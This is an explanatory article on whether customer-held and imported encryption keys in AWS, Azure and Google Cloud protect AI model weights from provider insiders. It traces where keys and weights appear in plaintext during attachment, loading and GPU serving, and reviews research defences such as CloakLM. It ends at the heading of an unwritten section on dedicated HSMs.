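# Customer-held encryption keys and what they withhold from cloud-provider insiders

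## How cloud encryption keys work and who the provider's insiders are

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud encrypt the data customers store with them. By default, the provider also generates, stores and uses the keys on the customer's behalf. As alternatives, all three companies let customers set the rules for a key, generate the key elsewhere and import it, or keep it on a device outside the provider's data centres. Vendors aim these options mainly at regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals. AI developers also have reason to want them, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model, can run it.

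A provider insider is an employee or contractor of the cloud provider who has privileged access to its systems or buildings. Customer-held keys protect data only partly from these insiders, because a cloud machine has to decrypt data before it can compute on it, and the machine belongs to the provider. The protection therefore depends on where the key is kept, and at least as much on who can trigger its use and where the decrypted result ends up.

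### Envelope encryption

The providers all use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts another. A data key (also called a data encryption key, or DEK) encrypts a single volume, file or object. A root key (also called a key encryption key, or KEK) encrypts data keys. The root key sits in a key manager, usually the provider's own key service: AWS Key Management Service (AWS KMS), Azure Key Vault or Google Cloud KMS.

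Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the steps for a customer who wants to do this by hand:

1. Generate a data key on the local machine.
2. Encrypt the data with it, preferably using AES-256, a standard cipher with a 32-byte key.
3. Have the key service encrypt, or "wrap", the data key under the root key.
4. Store the wrapped data key with the encrypted data.

To read the data, the customer fetches the encrypted data and the wrapped data key, has the key service unwrap (decrypt) the data key, and then decrypts the data with it. The root key stays in the key service, and the customer never sends the data there.

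Amazon Elastic Block Store (EBS), the AWS service for virtual disks, or volumes, does all this automatically. According to AWS, EBS requests a unique wrapped data key from AWS KMS for each new volume and stores it with the volume. When the customer attaches the volume to a machine, EBS sends AWS KMS a request to unwrap the key, and the host keeps the plaintext data key in memory while the volume is in use. Each request includes the volume's identifier, which AWS KMS binds cryptographically to the wrapped key. A request with the wrong identifier fails, and the customer's log shows which volume each unwrap was for.

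A model with 700 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has 1.4 terabytes of weights. If its owner stores them on four 350-gigabyte volumes, each encrypted with its own 32-byte data key, the secrecy of the stored model depends on 128 bytes of keys. Someone who copies all four volumes can't read the model without those keys. Written in hexadecimal, the keys are 256 characters long, short enough to copy by hand.

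AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes EBS volumes as using AES-256 in XTS mode, a variant for disks that takes two 32-byte keys. The sample log in AWS's *Amazon EC2 example one* accordingly shows a request for a 64-byte data key for a new volume. Four such volumes would need 256 bytes of keys. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* explains that a volume made from an encrypted snapshot (a saved copy of an earlier volume) reuses the snapshot's data key if the root key is the same. If a developer copies the weights this way for fifty machines, the same few data keys encrypt all fifty copies.

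Encrypting the weights directly with the key service would be impractical. Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so 1.4 terabytes would take about 21 million requests. Microsoft gives two further reasons for the extra layer: a service works faster with a key stored nearby, and limiting how much data each key encrypts lowers both the risk of compromise and the effort of replacing the key.

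Despite its name, the customer's root key sits below several keys that Google holds, though it is the highest key the customer controls. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes these upper layers. For a key with software protection, a master key for the location encrypts the customer's root key, and two further layers in Keystore, Google's internal key system, protect that master key. Every Cloud KMS server fetches a copy of the location's master key at startup and a fresh one each day.

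### Hardware security modules, trusted execution environments and attestation

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and has no command for revealing them in plaintext. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a physical device that safeguards keys and does the cryptographic processing. Because the processing happens inside, a caller can send in a wrapped data key and get back an unwrapped one without seeing the root key. AWS's *Key stores* states that root keys never leave its HSMs unencrypted, and that the devices have Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules. Some key services also offer keys without this protection. Google's software-protected keys, for example, are validated only at Level 1 of the older FIPS 140-2, and the assurance that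 they never leave Cloud KMS means that they stay within a system of ordinary servers. Even the best HSM guards only against extraction, so anyone with permission to call it can obtain the 128 bytes in four requests while the root key stays inside.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect data during computation. The processor isolates it so that the host's administrators should be unable to read its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, lists data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity as its three attributes in *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022). Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* describes the aim as reducing trust in the provider's operators, or removing their ability to access code and data during execution. These are different protections, and which one a given TEE provides depends on its hardware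 and configuration.

A remote customer also needs a way to check that the TEE exists and is running the right program. Attestation provides signed evidence of which code and configuration a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes an "attester" that produces the evidence, a "verifier" that checks it against a policy, and a "relying party" that decides what to do with the result. In one of the paper's use cases, a manufacturer's service releases a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after a protected environment on the device passes attestation. Releasing a key on this condition is called attested key release. The evidence identifies the code but does not guarantee its quality, so attestation still succeeds if the approved program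 has a flaw that leaks weights.

### The trade names

Vendors sell key arrangements under a handful of names and abbreviations, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Choosing the Right Key Responsibility Model* (2026), from an industry association, warns that the main ones have no agreed meaning. The most common uses are these:

| Name | What the customer does | Where the root key is | Does the provider receive unwrapped data keys? |
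|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-managed key (CMK or CMEK) | Sets the key's policy | Usually in the provider's key service | Yes, when its services use the data |
| Bring your own key (BYOK) | Generates the key and imports a copy | In the provider's key service | Yes |
| Hold your own key (HYOK), with an external key manager | Runs a key system that answers the provider's requests | Outside the provider | Yes |
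| Hold your own key (HYOK), with encryption before upload | Encrypts and decrypts on its own machines | Outside the provider | No |

"Customer-managed" means that the customer decides who may use the key, when it rotates and when it stops working. The term does not specify where the key is held. Microsoft allows customer-managed keys on the customer's premises or in the cloud, and Google uses the term for software, hardware and external keys. BYOK is a narrower term, and it gives less protection from provider insiders than its name suggests. Once the customer has imported the key, the provider's key service uses it like any other, and the Cloud Security Alliance says the provider can still decrypt the data.

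HYOK is the most confusing term, because vendors use it for two arrangements that differ in whether the provider can access the plaintext. In AWS's *External key stores*, it means that the root key stays in an external key manager, a system outside the provider's infrastructure that unwraps data keys at the provider's request. AWS services still receive the unwrapped data key, and some cache it briefly. Google uses HYOK in the same sense for its Cloud External Key Manager. Microsoft's *Data encryption models*, which expands the term as "Host Your Own Key", rates its security guarantees as similar to those of a customer-managed key in Azure Key Vault. That rating seems right, but the reason given, that the service has no access to the data key, conflicts with the page's own description, in which the Azure service decrypts the data key and performs the encryption and decryption.

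Microsoft has also sold the other arrangement under the same name. Its older HYOK product for Office documents used a single key that always stayed on the customer's premises. Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* describes a related product, in which the Office program on the user's computer encrypts a document before upload with two keys, one under the customer's control and another in Azure. Microsoft 365 services cannot read the stored file, so search, web editing and the Copilot assistant do not work on it.

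Cryptomathic, a vendor of key-management systems, defines HYOK as either encryption before upload or the use of an external key manager, then says that HYOK keeps data encrypted in the cloud at all times. That is true only of encryption before upload. The Cloud Security Alliance's claim that HYOK gives high assurance against decryption by the provider needs the same qualification. A developer who only wants to store a model can encrypt it before upload and keep the keys, as the name HYOK suggests. But to run the model in the cloud, the developer has to give a cloud machine access to the data keys.

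### Five kinds of insider

Insiders can access different things depending on their jobs. Five roles cover the main cases, though one person may hold more than one.

- The storage insider handles storage servers, disks or backups, and can copy the four volumes along with the wrapped data keys beside them. Microsoft's standard case for encryption at rest is close to this one: someone mishandles a drive during maintenance, and an attacker takes it away and tries to read it on another computer.
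- The host administrator controls the physical server or its hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines. This is the machine on which the data keys and weights are in plaintext while the model runs.
- The key-service operator runs the key service itself, which includes deploying its software, maintaining its database and looking after its HSMs.
- The support or service engineer has rights in the control plane, the internal services that carry out orders such as attaching a volume to a machine. This person may have no direct access to a key or a disk, but might be able to make a legitimate service reach one.
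- The data-centre technician has physical access and can pull a disk, open a running server or attach equipment to it.

Providers restrict their insiders' access to keys. Google Cloud states that no employee has access to unencrypted customer keys, and that engineers with access to the Cloud KMS database do not see keys in plaintext. Staff with a documented reason, such as a bug or a customer's problem, can see a key's metadata, including its access policy. At AWS, attaching a volume involves several internal services with separated duties, and AWS says that its hosts can use a customer's key only after a recent authorisation from the customer. These are the companies' own accounts, and they are specific enough to take seriously, but customers have limited means of checking them from outside.

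The support engineer is the easiest of the five to overlook. With customer-managed keys in Azure, the customer grants the storage or database service's identity the right to unwrap data keys, because the service could not work otherwise. An insider who could act as that service would not need access to the root key. Insiders could also collude, and a storage insider with the four volumes would need only one partner who can get four data keys unwrapped.

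### What an arrangement can withhold

A key arrangement can withhold three things from an insider: possession of the root key, the power to have it used, and the plaintext.

Possession means having a copy of the root key's bits. An insider with a copy can unwrap every data key encrypted under that root key, on any computer, without leaving an entry in the key service's log. HSMs are meant to prevent insiders from getting a copy, as is keeping the key outside the provider.

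Someone can have the key used if they can get a key manager to unwrap a data key, by holding permission, borrowing a service's permission or changing the policy. This gives them less power than possessing the key, because each use goes through a system that can log it, refuse it or stop responding. It may still be enough for an insider who needs only four data keys.

The plaintext is the readable data, here the weights. Having an unwrapped data key is nearly the same as having the plaintext, since anyone with the key who can also copy the volume can decrypt it.

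Withholding one of these does not withhold the others. A key-service operator who somehow obtained the root key would still need the volumes. A host administrator may have no copy of the root key and no right to call the key service, yet still control the machine that has just received the data keys through a legitimate request. The customer also cannot easily take back what a host already has. AWS says that when a customer disables an EBS volume's root key, the next attempt to attach the volume fails, but a machine that already has it attached keeps reading and writing with the data key in its memory.

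## Where keys and weights are in plaintext while a model runs

To run a model, its owner has to load the weights from the encrypted volumes into the memory of several GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Suppose a developer keeps the 1.4-terabyte model on its four volumes and rents a P7, an Nvidia server from AWS. The P7 became available on December 1, 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). AWS builds its current servers on a design it calls the Nitro System, in which separate cards with their own processors handle storage and networking, and a small hypervisor does little beyond dividing up the main processor and its memory.

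### From the volume to the host

The developer begins by asking AWS to attach a volume to the machine. AWS gives this account of what follows:

1. The control plane checks that the developer may attach volumes. Several internal services then pass the order to the Nitro Controller, the component that manages the host.
2. The EBS control plane sends AWS KMS the wrapped data key, along with the public key of the host where the developer's machine is running.
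3. AWS KMS checks that the developer may also use the root key, and unwraps the data key.
4. Before sending the data key anywhere, AWS KMS encrypts it again with the host's public key. It then travels over a connection that is itself encrypted.
5. The Nitro card on that host decrypts the data key with a private key that no other machine has. It keeps the result in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes, until the developer detaches the volume.
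6. The card presents the volume to the developer's machine as an ordinary disk. It decrypts each block the machine reads, and encrypts each block the machine writes before the block leaves the card.

The storage insider gains nothing from this sequence, because the storage servers handle only encrypted blocks and wrapped keys. The key-service operator comes closest to the plaintext data key at steps 3 and 4, when the key is briefly unencrypted inside AWS KMS. Someone tapping the network between AWS KMS and the host would have to break two layers of encryption.

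The support engineer could try to obtain the data key at step 2. AWS KMS encrypts the data key to a public key that the EBS control plane supplies, so an insider who could make the control plane supply a different public key might receive the data key on another machine. The walk-through mentions no separate check that the public key belongs to a genuine host, though there may well be one. AWS describes other obstacles. The host system needs a recent authorisation from the customer, so the insider would have to tamper with a real attachment. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, each control-plane service may call only the operations it needs, and the Nitro Controller logs every action.

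Once the four volumes are attached, the four data keys sit in plaintext on the host, but AWS's guides differ on where. The guide to how EBS uses AWS KMS puts them "in hypervisor memory", while the guide to EBS encryption puts them in the Nitro hardware, as the walk-through does. The difference matters for the host administrator because the hypervisor runs on the main processor, while the Nitro card is a separate computer. The Nitro version is more specific and probably describes the current servers. On those servers, a host administrator would need some way to change or query the card's software. A technician would have to probe the card while it was running, since pulling it out would erase the keys.

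Neither of them needs the keys, though, if they can read what the card hands over.

### Guest memory

When the developer's software loads the model, every block it reads arrives decrypted in guest memory, the ordinary memory of the rented machine. A host administrator could read the blocks there, because in a conventional design the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. A technician might also tap or remove the memory modules.

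Many of AWS's servers encrypt their main memory, which helps against the technician. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the processors that do this, including AWS's own Graviton chips from the second generation on and recent Intel and AMD models. Memory encryption does much less against someone who controls the hypervisor, because the processor decrypts memory for any software that has permission to read it. AMD's SEV-SNP feature, which AWS offers on some machine types, goes further. AWS says each machine using it has its own memory key.

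The developer can also add encryption inside the rented machine. AWS suggests an encrypting filesystem. The Nitro card would then handle only ciphertext, and its data keys alone would not be enough to read the weights. But the filesystem's own key would be in guest memory, along with the decrypted weights.

Reading 1.4 terabytes from network volumes is slow, so a developer might copy the weights to solid-state disks inside the server to speed up restarts. AWS encrypts these disks with keys that a hardware module in the server generates, and customers can't supply their own. The customer's root key therefore doesn't protect this copy, wherever that root key is held. The module destroys its keys when the developer stops or terminates the machine.

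### GPU memory

Finally, the weights move from guest memory to the GPUs' own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its cards. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that one copy can stay there through millions of requests because the GPUs read the weights to compute each output but never change them.

In ordinary deployments, the PCIe transfer and the contents of HBM are unencrypted. According to Jain and colleagues, even GPUs with a confidential-computing mode restrict who can read HBM but do not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every read would be too slow. The host administrator and the technician are again the two insiders with a possible route to the plaintext. The key-service operator has no route to it because it finished handling the data keys before the first weight was read.

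Some chip designs avoid holding plaintext in an accelerator's main memory. *Tessera* (2026) proposes one for small devices in which the processor and the accelerator share memory. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory, and the chip decrypts them only into a small memory of its own, which it wipes if another task interrupts. Someone who froze the shared memory chips or tapped their connections would get only ciphertext. The same approach might not work on a data-centre GPU, which has to read weights at a far higher rate.

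### What revoking the root key does

Suppose the developer now suspects an insider and disables the root key. AWS KMS refuses requests to use it almost immediately, but the attached volumes keep working because the Nitro card already has their data keys. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that the result is the same under any key arrangement, whether the customer deletes imported key material, disconnects a dedicated HSM cluster or shuts off an external key manager.

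The data key stays in the Nitro hardware until the developer detaches the volume, so AWS advises customers to detach a volume before they disable its key.

Detaching the volumes does not remove weights that the machine has already read, so a fully loaded model can keep answering requests from GPU memory. To clear those weights, the developer has to shut down the serving software, and preferably the whole machine. The developer cannot erase a copy that an insider has already taken.

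The other two large providers handle this differently. Microsoft says that Azure shuts down virtual machines whose disks depend on a disabled key, and that disk reads and writes generally begin to fail after an hour. Google Cloud does nothing by default, but a customer can choose to have the machine stop. Azure's default makes revocation more effective, because a stopped machine is no longer working on the weights in its memory. The shutdown is more useful against a thief with stolen customer credentials than against a provider insider, because the provider's own software carries it out.

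Developers often keep weights in object storage, which stores whole files rather than disk blocks. With server-side encryption in Amazon S3, AWS's object store, S3 has AWS KMS unwrap the data key, then decrypts the file itself before sending it over an encrypted connection. The weights are therefore in plaintext on S3's own machines during each download, whereas EBS storage servers never hold them in plaintext. An engineer who could act inside S3 would be closer to the weights than one who could act inside the EBS storage servers.

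Revocation takes effect faster in S3 because S3 normally calls AWS KMS for every request involving a file encrypted under a KMS key (AWS, *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*). If the developer's software fetched the weights in 64-megabyte pieces, loading the model once would take about 22,000 such calls.

Customers can avoid most requests to AWS KMS by turning on S3 Bucket Keys. AWS KMS then issues a short-lived key for the whole bucket (a container for files), which S3 keeps and uses to protect the data keys of individual files. This can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. But later requests that rely on the bucket key don't reach AWS KMS and aren't checked against the root key's policy. The customer's log also has fewer and less specific KMS entries. Each account or role that makes requests still appears, because S3 fetches a bucket key at least once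 for each, but the entries name the bucket instead of the file.

With Bucket Keys on, S3 caches data keys for what AWS calls a few minutes, and requests can keep succeeding for that long after the customer cuts off the root key. An EBS volume's data key stays on the card for as long as the volume is attached, even if that is months.

### Research on weights in accelerator memory

Researchers have shown that at least some of these routes work. *Hermes Attack* (2020) showed that an attacker who can only observe the PCIe traffic between a server's processor and GPU could reconstruct a neural network with no loss of accuracy, even if both chips are well protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, so of the five insiders, the technician is the one who could carry it out.

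CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is a defence against attacks of this kind. They describe three positions from which someone might obtain weights during use:

- another host or virtual machine in the same data centre that can reach the GPU's memory over a shared network or through spare PCIe capacity
- another customer's GPU on the same high-speed connections
- a person with physical access to the hardware

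The attacker gets raw bytes from any of these, with no record of which bytes belong to which layer of the model. In practice this hardly slows the attacker, because serving software places weights in long contiguous stretches and a predictable order.

CloakLM removes that order. It loads the model's layers in random sequence and scatters their contents across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages, which it can reshuffle while the model runs. It also fills idle PCIe capacity with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over the same link. The model's software still works normally because the GPU translates the addresses it uses into the scattered locations. CloakLM takes about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used packages for running models.

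Jain and colleagues tested it on Nvidia L40S GPUs, using language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and, for the PCIe attack, a small binary classifier.

| Test | Ordinary serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory dump in about eight hours | 11 GB | Not even 64 MB |
| Share of address ranges in contiguous memory, 8-billion-parameter model | 91.41% | 2.38% |
| Accuracy of the classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5, the level of guessing |
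| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

CloakLM caused little delay. Response times did not measurably change when it reshuffled memory once every 1,500 iterations, and each shuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds. The dummy traffic lengthened loading by 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 35.5 seconds for the largest. Jain and colleagues give the rate as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but their figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion parameters better. At that rate, a model with 700 billion parameters would take about 13 minutes longer to load.

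These results are good evidence that CloakLM defeats the attacks it was built against, but weaker evidence that it achieves its larger aim of making a stolen model as expensive to rebuild as training one from scratch. The attacker in the memory test only tried different orderings of the contiguous pieces until the model gave a known correct output, and eight hours is a short trial. Jain and colleagues emulated the PCIe attack in software, without the physical snooping hardware. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the shuffling and had designed a method around it. The slower copying also gives little protection against an insider, who could still finish within a night shift. At the measured rates, copying 1.4 terabytes over one link would take about 22 minutes normally and about four hours with CloakLM.

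A bigger limitation for anyone worried about the provider's staff is that CloakLM assumes the host running the model is sound, including its operating system, hypervisor, drivers and firmware. Jain and colleagues say that someone who controls these, or who can read the record of where each page went, can defeat any defence based on memory layout. CloakLM may therefore hinder a technician, or an insider working from a neighbouring machine, but it does not protect against a host administrator who controls the hypervisor.

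*GPUBreach* (2026) considers a different attacker, one whose program shares a GPU with the victim's. The attacker uses Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some memory cells disturbs their neighbours, to gain access to the rest of the GPU's memory. In one experiment the attacker read out a model's weights and compared simple statistics, such as their average and spread, with those of known models. Fine-tuned versions of the Llama models matched their own family with similarity scores of 0.99 or higher. This identified the family but did not produce a working copy of the model, a step the paper leaves to later research. The danger is also smaller for very large models because, as Jain and colleagues point out, they usually have whole servers to themselves. But the experiment shows that weights remain recognisable after fine-tuning, which is some reason for caution about relying on scrambled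 memory to hide them.

### The provider's answer

AWS says that no person or system, including its most privileged staff, can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff maintain the hosts with a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. When a rare fault appears, AWS's engineers can't examine the live server and have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate hardware. A company would be unlikely to accept that inconvenience if its engineers had easier access to the servers, which makes AWS's claim somewhat more credible.

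AWS says the same of data that customers send to a GPU or other AI accelerator. Amazon also states as a principle that the operator of AI infrastructure must be unable to access model weights.

Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a presentation by an AWS vice-president, reports that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's claims about it. He adds that the restrictions on operators are part of AWS's service terms, so a breach would have legal consequences. According to AWS, one of the claims NCC Group examined was that no employee can deploy code directly onto hosts. That claim doesn't rule out indirect deployment, because somebody still writes the software for the Nitro cards and the hypervisor, and AWS has a process for releasing it. An insider who could corrupt that process would have much of the power that a host administrator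 has elsewhere.

AWS has since added a mathematical proof for part of the hypervisor. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component that all access to a virtual machine's memory must pass through. AWS's engineers proved that it keeps one machine's private data from any unauthorised reader. The proof, which Wilson puts at 330,000 lines, is much stronger than testing because it covers every possible sequence of the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS launched the component on machines with its Graviton5 processors. Saidi's announcement does not extend it to GPU servers, where a large model's weights would be.

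To guard against the technician, AWS relies mainly on controlling access to the building. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, video surveillance, at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before anyone reaches the data-centre floor, and routine audits of who has entered. These measures are sensible, but unlike removing logins from a server, they work by limiting who can get near the hardware. They don't encrypt the contents of GPU memory. For this reason, Jain and colleagues treat the physical hardware as untrusted.

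All of these protections come from how the host is designed and how the data centre is run, so they apply equally to a customer who uses AWS's default key settings and to one who keeps the root key on their own premises. The second customer has more control over whether the next attachment succeeds. Once it has succeeded, both customers have plaintext data keys on the same kind of card and plaintext weights in the same kind of memory, and both depend on AWS's design to keep insiders out.

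## Keys made by the customer and imported into the provider's key service

A developer who wants more control over the root key than AWS gives by default can generate the key elsewhere and import a copy into AWS KMS, which vendors call bring your own key (BYOK). Importing a key does not change the path from the volume to the GPU, so any extra protection has to come from what happens inside the key service. AWS already restricts what its own staff can do there, so an imported key is only worth having if it prevents something those restrictions don't.

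### What AWS's operators can do with an ordinary key

AWS KMS consists of hosts, which receive customers' requests, and hardware security modules (HSMs), which do the cryptography. When AWS KMS generates a root key, an HSM encrypts it under a domain key that the region's HSMs share, and the service stores the encrypted copy outside the HSMs. To use the root key, a host sends the encrypted copy to an HSM, which decrypts it and holds the plaintext in volatile memory for a few milliseconds. AWS says nobody, including its own operators, has a way to view or export the plaintext, even during disaster recovery.

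AWS staff administer the HSMs by sending them signed commands. According to AWS, each KMS operator signs with a hardware token, and administrative actions on the HSMs require several employees. Before running such a command, the HSM checks that the signatures satisfy a quorum rule (AWS, *Internal communication security*). The HSMs also accept no new software while they hold keys, and AWS (2022) explained in a presentation that staff must wipe an HSM before updating it.

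According to AWS's *Domains and domain state*, a quorum of operators can still add operators, add HSMs and change the quorum rules. Each HSM that joins receives the domain keys, encrypted to its own public key. Operators have a command for checking that a new HSM is genuine, but if enough of them colluded, they could perhaps admit a device of their own and recover every root key in the region. AWS may well have further controls against this. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), the public description of the HSM for its federal validation, leaves the number of required signatures to AWS's configuration, so a customer can't tell from it how many operators would have to collude.

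An insider may find it easier to use a root key than to copy it. The policy lists an encrypted root key and a wrapped data key as inputs to the HSM's decryption command, but not the customer's access rules. AWS says the hosts check those rules before they pass a request to an HSM. An insider who could alter the hosts' software might therefore get an HSM to unwrap a data key without obtaining the root key. AWS guards against this by requiring several people to approve updates to that software, under review by an independent group within Amazon.

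The HSM can return the unwrapped data key to the host over an encrypted session, which gives the host the key in plaintext. Or the request can include a public key, and the HSM then encrypts the data key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This is probably how AWS KMS sends EBS data keys to a Nitro card. If so, the plaintext data keys never appear on the AWS KMS hosts during a normal attachment.

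Outside assessors have checked parts of this design. The FIPS validation covers the HSM but not the hosts that decide which requests reach it. AWS also lists several broader audits of the service, including SOC reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's internal controls. One of these controls, cited in AWS's 2022 presentation, is that "no single AWS employee can gain access to the key material". The word "single" makes this assurance weaker than AWS's own claim that nobody can gain access, and the assurance covers possession of the key rather than its use.

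### How the import works

To import a root key for the four volumes, the developer follows these steps in AWS KMS:

1. Generate a 256-bit key outside AWS, preferably in an HSM, and keep a copy.
2. Create an empty key entry in AWS KMS, then download a public wrapping key and an import token tied to that entry. An AWS HSM holds the matching private key. Utimaco's *Download Public Key and Import Token*, a guide from an HSM manufacturer, gives both items a life of 24 hours.
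3. Encrypt the root key with the public key, either directly or by way of an intermediate AES key.
4. Upload the encrypted root key with the token, and set an expiry time if wanted. AWS's *Step 4* allows up to 365 days and sets no minimum.
5. An AWS HSM decrypts the root key and encrypts it again under the domain key.

After import, AWS KMS handles the key much as it handles keys it creates. The same domain key protects both kinds, and the HSM uses the same commands to encrypt and decrypt with them. AWS (2025) confirms that its validated HSMs protect both created and imported keys.

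In step 2, the developer encrypts the root key with whatever public key AWS KMS supplies, and AWS's instructions include no check that this public key came from a genuine HSM. An insider who could substitute another public key on the hosts would receive the root key itself. A root key that AWS generates isn't exposed to this attack, because it never travels into the service.

Google Cloud partly closes this gap. When the customer imports a root key into an HSM, Google supplies a signed statement from the HSM that made the wrapping key. The wrapping key expires after three days. Customers can also import a root key with software protection, but then no HSM protects it. In Azure Key Vault, the customer creates the wrapping key in the vault and prepares the upload with a tool from their HSM's manufacturer. An expiry date restricts a root key less in Azure than in AWS, because Key Vault still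 unwraps data keys with an expired root key so that customers can recover old data.

### What the customer gains

The developer now knows where the root key came from. This helps a company that has to use a particular random-number source, or that doubts AWS's. The developer must still partly trust AWS's random numbers, because AWS KMS generates the data keys that encrypt the volumes. If those keys were guessable, even a perfectly random root key wouldn't protect the weights.

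The developer also has a copy of the root key and needs it. AWS's *Protecting imported key material* warns that the customer holds the only failsafe copy, because AWS KMS can't automatically restore imported keys after some region-wide failures. AWS keeps offline HSMs to safeguard the keys it generates, but its *Durability protection* states that this safeguard doesn't cover imported keys. If AWS KMS loses or deletes the key and the developer has lost the copy, the volumes are permanently unreadable.

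That copy can also be stolen. A storage insider who has the four volumes could get the key from someone in the developer's own office instead of from a partner inside AWS KMS. An AWS-generated key doesn't exist in usable form outside AWS's HSMs, so importing a key can make this kind of theft easier.

The more useful gain against insiders is that the customer can delete an imported key immediately and import it again later. A customer can disable any customer-managed key at once, but if AWS generated it, the encrypted root key stays in AWS's storage for 7 to 30 days after the customer requests deletion. Once the customer deletes an imported key, AWS KMS can't unwrap the data keys until the customer imports it again, even if an insider could get past the access checks. An encrypted copy that someone had saved should also become unusable, because the HSMs replace the domain key daily and eventually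 drop the old ones. Deletion doesn't remove data keys already on a Nitro card.

The customer has to trust AWS's claim that the deletion happened. AWS cites the need to prove removal "by independent means" as a reason to keep keys in a dedicated HSM cluster instead.

### The placebo charge

Kalman (2022), a security architect, calls BYOK a placebo in *Bring Your Own Key*. He argues that it works more like "share your own key", because customers lose control over the key's use once the provider has it. The only benefit he sees is assurance about the key's randomness, and he doubts even that, because a customer who distrusts the provider's generator for root keys has no reason to trust it for data keys.

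He is right about the data keys, and largely right about insiders while the imported key is in the service, because the HSM, the hosts and the people who run them are the same as before. Chuvakin and Segel (2020), who worked for Google Cloud, make a similar concession about HSMs in general in *Unlocking the mystery of stronger security key management*. They write that the customer of a provider-hosted HSM still relies on the provider's handling of the hardware, and that access to the key's use "is not inherently more secure" than with software keys. Even so, they recommend the provider's own key service for most situations, and external keys only where regulation or business requirements call for them.

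Customers have some control over how an imported key is used, contrary to Kalman's claim that they have none. They write the key's policy, see its use in their logs, and can disable it, though they can do the same with an ordinary customer-managed key. BYOK adds immediate deletion, which Kalman's argument gives too little weight. A company that stores an old model for a year without running it could delete the imported root key for that time. No group of AWS insiders could then unwrap the company's data keys unless one of them had captured the root key beforehand.

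In *Bring your own key (BYOK) was a lie!*, Eckert, who writes for the confidential-computing software vendor Edgeless Systems, argues that keys in use sit in plaintext in the cloud service's memory, where anyone with access to it can take them. This isn't true of root keys in AWS KMS, which are in plaintext only inside the HSMs. It is closer to the truth for data keys, which have to reach the service or host that decrypts the data. His objection is therefore a good argument for protecting the machine that uses the data, but it applies whenever that machine receives the data keys, no matter where the root key came from.

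### A very short expiry

In its guidance on external key stores, which keep the root key outside AWS, AWS suggests that importing a key with a very brief expiry "might provide a similar level of control" without the performance or availability risks of an external store.

Suppose the developer imports the root key each morning with a one-hour expiry, attaches the four volumes, and lets AWS KMS delete the key. The model keeps running because the Nitro card still holds the data keys. For the other 23 hours, AWS KMS cannot unwrap the data keys for an insider or for a thief with the developer's credentials. For a model that starts once a day, this is fairly close to switching off an external key manager between uses, and it costs much less to run.

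A one-hour import works badly for anything that needs the root key all day. If a server fails in the afternoon, its replacement can't attach the volumes until the developer imports the key again. Software that reads encrypted files from S3 would start failing soon after the hour was up. The developer could automate the imports, but each one needs a fresh wrapping key and token, and the system doing this would have to stay online with access to the root key. That brings back some of the availability risk AWS says this method avoids. If the imports run back to back, the key is always in AWS KMS and the short expiry achieves little.

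An external key manager receives each unwrap request separately, so the customer can refuse individual requests and keep a separate record of the rest. An imported key doesn't allow this, whatever its expiry setting, because AWS KMS approves or refuses every request by itself during the hour when the key is present.

To make the key usable again, the developer has to import the same key material each time, so a copy captured during one window would still unwrap the data keys months later. AWS lets customers rotate to new material, but the key stops working unless the old material is present too. AWS's comparison is reasonable for withdrawing access between uses, but it is wrong for possession, since the provider has the root key during each window, and for control over individual uses.

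### The result for each insider

- The storage insider can copy the same encrypted volumes and wrapped data keys as before. Once the developer deletes the imported key, a partner inside AWS KMS can no longer help to unwrap them.
- The host administrator loses nothing, because the data keys and weights reach the host in the same form.
- The key-service operator is the insider whose position changes most. While the imported key is present, this person faces the same HSMs and quorum rules as with an AWS-generated key, and has the import itself as an extra chance to intercept it. After deletion, there is no root key left to use.
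- The support or service engineer faces the same checks whichever kind of key the developer chooses. AWS says that customers can disable the roles its support staff use. Deletion adds a firmer barrier, since even a service with valid authorisation can't get a data key unwrapped.
- The data-centre technician would find an imported key no easier to extract from an HSM than any other. The device has a hard metal case with no removable cover, and AWS says that a shutdown or reset erases its memory. Its security policy claims no defences against non-invasive attacks, such as measuring its power use from outside. A technician after the weights would probably do better at the GPU server, where importing the root key makes no difference.

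## Dedicated hardware security modules: AWS CloudHSM and Azure Managed HSM

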